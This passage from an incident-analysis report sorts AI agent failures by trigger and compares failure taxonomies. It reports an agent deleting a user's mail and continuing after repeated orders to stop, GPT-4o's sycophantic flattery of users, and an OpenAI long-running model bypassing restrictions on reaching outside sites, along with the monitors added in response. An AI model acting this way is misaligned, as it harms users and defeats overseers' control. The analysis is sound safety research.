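Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Suppose two engineers sort 100 incidents by trigger and agree on 90. If both use the three classes equally often, kappa is 0.85. If both label 80 incidents as changes and put 10 in each of the other classes, they would agree on 66 by chance, and kappa is 0.71. Nobody has yet measured kappa for the trigger classes used here.

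Documented incidents can test the other two requirements. The three below have first-hand accounts, one from a user and two from the developer.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue blamed compaction when her OpenClaw agent cleared her inbox without permission, which would make accumulation the trigger. But the agent may also have had standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to someone who suspected this. She had deleted all such instructions she could find, but thought she might have missed something. If one remained, then after compaction the agent would have had an instruction to be proactive and no rule holding it back. Accumulation would still be the trigger, because the compaction came last, and the leftover instruction would be a contributing condition.

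Two reruns could test whether accumulation triggered the failure, one with Yue's rule restored and one with any leftover instruction removed. Her posts mention neither, so accumulation remains a potential trigger, and the compaction experiment that researchers later modelled on her case makes it plausible.

Compaction does not explain why the agent kept going when Yue told it to stop. The screenshot that Willison reproduces shows that she asked a question at 6:00 pm and gave three orders to stop in the next three minutes, while the agent kept running commands. It doesn't show whether the harness held her messages back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model read them and carried on. In the first case the harness would need a way to interrupt the agent, and in the second the model would need to obey orders to stop.

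Yue ended the incident by killing the processes on her computer. The agent then told her it had saved a hard rule to its memory that it must get approval before acting. That rule protects her only if the harness puts it back into the context after every compaction. It is unclear whether she recovered her mail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the agent had "irreversibly deleted" more than 200 emails. Yue does not say this in her quoted posts, and a comment in one of the agent's commands refers to trashing mail, which people can often undo.

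### The sycophantic update

ChatGPT mostly answers questions instead of carrying out tasks, so its 2025 sycophancy problem lies at the edge of this classification. The incident is still a useful test because its dates are unusually clear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

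The trigger was a change, and the evidence for this is stronger than in Yue's case. The rollback was a rough version of the rerun that undoes outside changes, and more balanced answers returned with the old model. But it implicates only the update as a whole, which combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They were meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Confirming this would require training versions with and without each change, and OpenAI's account describes no such test.

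Stored memories and the system prompt may also have contributed. OpenAI saw cases where a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the behaviour. But OpenAI had edited the prompt as an emergency repair, so the differences could be part of that repair rather than the cause.

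The model showed no sign of failing, and its pleasant answers helped it pass the tests. The few users who tried it before the release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model.

The four specification cases fit this incident badly because they compare what an agent does with the instructions in its context, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, influenced GPT-4o through training. If the Model Spec counts as the specification, it was right and the model departed from it, since it discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described the problem this way to Fortune. The specification was wrong if it was the training reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, supports this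 second reading because it attributes the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. An investigator should record both readings, since only the second identifies what OpenAI had to change.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems during limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model worked on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and bypassed restrictions meant to keep it from reaching outside sites. OpenAI soon closed the public submission, but other participants had already seen and used the method.

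The published account doesn't establish what triggered the failure. The trigger could be a change, because the model was new and earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. It could also be accumulation, since OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, though it does not link this finding to the incident. Or the failure may not have emerged over time, since the two instructions conflicted from the start and the model might have done the same on its first day. In any case, the model needed about an hour to get past the restrictions, so a shorter test would have missed the problem.

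Repeating the Slack instruction just before the model submitted its results would help separate these explanations. OpenAI did replay some situations in which the model had misbehaved, but it did so to test new safeguards.

This model found another way to do what the restrictions were meant to prevent. None of the six reactions listed earlier describes this, so the list needs a seventh entry, *circumvents the obstacle*. This reaction calls for a different kind of monitoring, because a check on single actions may block one attempt but approve each step of the next. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

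OpenAI paused access to the model after incidents like this one. Besides adding the monitor, it built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions for longer and gave users a better view of the model's work. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Because OpenAI made these changes together, we can't tell which of them were necessary.

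### The three incidents compared

| | Yue's inbox | GPT-4o update | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerged over time? | Yes, after weeks of success in a test inbox | Yes, compared with the previous version | Unknown |
| Trigger | Accumulation (potential) | Change in the model | Unknown |
| Contributing conditions | Possibly a leftover instruction to be proactive | Stored memories in some cases | Conflicting instructions |
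| Onset | Sudden | Sudden, over a two-day release | Unknown |
| Agent's reaction | Continued without warning, despite orders to stop | Continued silently | Circumvented the restrictions |
| Repair | Yue killed the processes; recovery of the mail unknown | Edited prompt, then rollback | Pause, new tests, retraining and monitoring |
| Distributional shift | Covariate shift to a far larger inbox | None at first, as the model changed and not its input | Probably longer runs than the tests covered |
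| Specification | Rule lost from view; unknown whether the model saw the orders to stop | Model Spec right, training reward wrong | Conflicting; unknown whether the Slack instruction was still visible |

The classes separate the two incidents with at least a probable trigger. Going back to an older model would not have restored Yue's instruction. Extra text in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI still had to withdraw the update. For the long-running model, the classification mainly shows which facts are missing.

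Three incidents are a weak test, because a classification that failed on half of all incidents would still handle three random ones correctly one time in eight. These three were also not a random sample, since they were chosen because first-hand accounts of them exist.

### What other taxonomies count

Other researchers have sorted agents' failures in ways that overlap with this classification but start from different material. MAST, a taxonomy from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), lists 14 ways in which groups of cooperating agents fail. Microsoft's taxonomy, first published in 2025, comes from the company's red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied software faults in 40 open-source projects. (This is not the group that studied goal misgeneralisation.)

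| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Evidence | Treatment of time | Coder agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failures of cooperating agents, in 14 modes | Records of runs | Order of events within a run | 0.88 |
| Microsoft | Possible security and safety failures | Threat modelling | No separate dimension, though some attacks act after a delay | No coded incidents |
| Shah and colleagues | Faults in code, in 34 types | 385 problem reports and fixes | Some causes involve outside software that changes | 0.83 and 0.86, but for selecting and sorting projects |
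| Wang and colleagues, on long tasks | Reasons for failed runs, in 7 overlapping categories | More than 3,100 runs in four settings | Number of steps a task requires | 0.61 between two people |
| Wang and colleagues, on people and agents | Breakdowns between people and agents, in 12 overlapping modes | 695 public incidents | A separate "over time" stage with three modes | 0.74 to 0.93 |

Each scheme can label the same incident differently without contradicting the others. In the study of people and agents, Yue's case is an example of a failed intervention, because she could not stop the agent from her phone. In the study of long tasks, it would probably be a memory limitation, because an instruction dropped out of the context. MAST has a failure mode for lost conversation history. Shah and colleagues would look for the defect in OpenClaw's code. These labels cover what the user could do,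 what the agent lacked and which component to fix. The trigger explains why the failure happened that day and not in the preceding weeks.

### How they treat time

Wang and colleagues' seven categories for long tasks come closest to the trigger classes. Roughly, memory limitation and "catastrophic forgetting" correspond to accumulation, the build-up of earlier errors corresponds to self-generated triggers, and disturbances in the environment correspond to change. But they measure a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so a task they count as long can take ten minutes.

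Their scheme makes a distinction that the trigger classes don't, and it matters for repairs. Memory limitation means that a fact or rule has left the context, while catastrophic forgetting means that it is still there and the agent ignores it. Their example of the latter is an email agent that was told never to answer requests from outside domains. After hundreds of turns of routine work it answered one, with the rule still in its context. Restoring lost text can't fix this failure because the rule is still there, so the harness might instead repeat the rule near the end of the context. This report classifies both cases as accumulation and distinguishes them only by the specification entry, which is "lost from view" for the first and "visible but not followed" for the second.

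The "over time" stage in the study of people and agents exposes a larger gap in the classification, because the trigger classes cover changes in or around the agent but leave out the person supervising it. One of the stage's three modes is drift in the agent's behaviour (56 of the 695 incidents). The other two can occur even if the agent stays the same. Permissions may outlive their purpose (44 incidents), or people may come to depend on the agent (54). For example, a Tesla driver had used Autopilot for months before his fatal crash. Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes of that trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. A supervisor who has stopped checking does not cause the agent's error but may let it become a failure, so an investigator should record the lack of checking as a contributing condition.

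The study's category for behavioural drift includes failures that need different fixes. In one, customers spent three weeks persuading a vending agent to give away its stock. In another, ChatGPT addressed people by names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even if they had switched memory off. A firm limit on discounts might have prevented the first failure but would not have helped with the second.

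Shah and colleagues provide some evidence on how often outside changes cause faults. They attribute 79 of 361 root causes to "dependency drift", in which other software that an agent relies on is no longer compatible with it. They attribute another 42 to unstable connections to models and 12 to unstable outside services. Together, the three categories make up 37 per cent of the root causes. But not all of these faults emerged over time. In one example, a program would not install on Windows because it needed a library that did not support the system.

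Only eight of the faults classified in the study concerned memory management. Memory failures could still be common in use, because the study draws on problems that developers reported and fixed in code, and a summary that drops a rule may produce no error message for anyone to report.

Their data also show that some symptoms indicate their cause more reliably than others. Dependency drift caused 26 of 28 installation errors. The most common cause of odd agent behaviour, complexity in managing the agent's state, accounted for only 12 of 24 cases. An engineer can therefore often diagnose a failed installation from the error alone, but odd behaviour requires further tests.

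### How well coders agree

In the study of people and agents, Wang and colleagues had two researchers independently code 139 incidents. The researchers' agreement was lowest for behavioural drift, with a kappa of 0.74. That may be because coders can recognise drift only if a report describes how the agent behaved before the failure, and many news stories start with the failure. If so, coders will have the same difficulty with the trigger classes.

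In the study of long tasks, two people agreed with a kappa of 0.61 on 40 failed runs, while a language model agreed with one human annotator at 0.84. The higher figure measures how closely the model matched one person's reading, including any peculiarities that a second person would dispute, so it does not show that the model is a better judge than a person.

Shah and colleagues report agreement only on which projects to include; two researchers settled the fault labels through discussion. Kappa was 0.32 on the first attempt at selecting projects and rose to 0.83 after they refined the criteria. This suggests that new definitions can work badly until several people have tried them on the same cases. The agreement figures for the different taxonomies should not be ranked, because the coders had different evidence and different numbers of labels to choose from.

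### Triggers inferred after the event

Investigators usually infer a trigger when they already know the outcome. Because compaction is a well-known cause of failures, they may blame it whenever an agent with a long history breaks a rule. Controlled reruns are the best way to test that inference, but a single rerun is weak evidence. In the experiment modelled on Yue's case, agents that had lost the constraint deleted mail in 28 of 75 sessions. At that rate, a rerun has a 63 per cent chance of ending without deletions even if nothing has been repaired. It takes seven such reruns in a row to bring the probability of getting this result by chance below 5 per cent.

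Reruns also need an accurate copy of the original situation. OpenAI cautions that its replays might not reproduce the misbehaviour, partly because it could not reconstruct the environment perfectly. A customer who rents a model will probably have more trouble with this than its developer, so many triggers will have to stay labelled "potential".

### Combined causes and thin records

Another objection is that failures rarely have a single cause. The counts in the study of people and agents add up to 1,142 labels for 695 incidents, or about 1.6 per incident. Assigning each incident to only one class would discard much of that information.

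Multi-label coding, which marks every condition that contributed to a failure, partly answers the objection if the investigator also records which condition arose last. For a ChatGPT user whose stored memories made the sycophancy worse, both accumulation and change would apply, but only the change explains why the problem began in late April. Coders could then measure their agreement separately for each label and for which condition arose last.

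Incomplete records are a harder problem. Wang and colleagues took their incidents from two public databases, and neither records how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether anyone had to approve them or whether the result was reversible. To identify a trigger, an investigator would also need the exact text the model saw before it acted, earlier versions of its memory, the versions of the model and harness, and the date the agent last succeeded at similar work. Operators can save most of this automatically, but nobody can recover it later from a news report. Counts of triggers in public incidents would also be unreliable, because the databases may over-represent severe failures and consumer products.

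A blank cell is still useful if it shows the next investigator what to look for. But if most cells stay blank for most incidents, the classification fails the requirement that it work with the evidence people have. The incidents here can't show whether most cells would usually stay blank, because their accounts are unusually detailed.

### Whether the classes will last

The trigger classes may also be too specific to the agents of 2026, which keep notes in files, search them and summarise their context when it fills up. If harnesses pinned rules by default and developers trained models to retain instructions on long runs, as OpenAI says it has done, some accumulation failures could become rare.

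That would make the class smaller, but the class would still be valid. None of the three triggers requires a language model. The Patriot battery, for example, failed through accumulation in 1991. The advice on repairs will probably become outdated sooner, since pinning a rule is pointless in a harness that never removes text.

Agents that continually update their own weights would be a harder test of the classification. Today, an engineer can restore a lost rule without correcting the agent's mistakes, or correct the mistakes without restoring the rule, because both are stored as text. If the agent stored everything it learned in the same weights, she might be unable to change one without affecting the other. The distinction between accumulation and self-generated triggers would still make sense, but engineers might no longer be able to do the reruns used to tell them apart.
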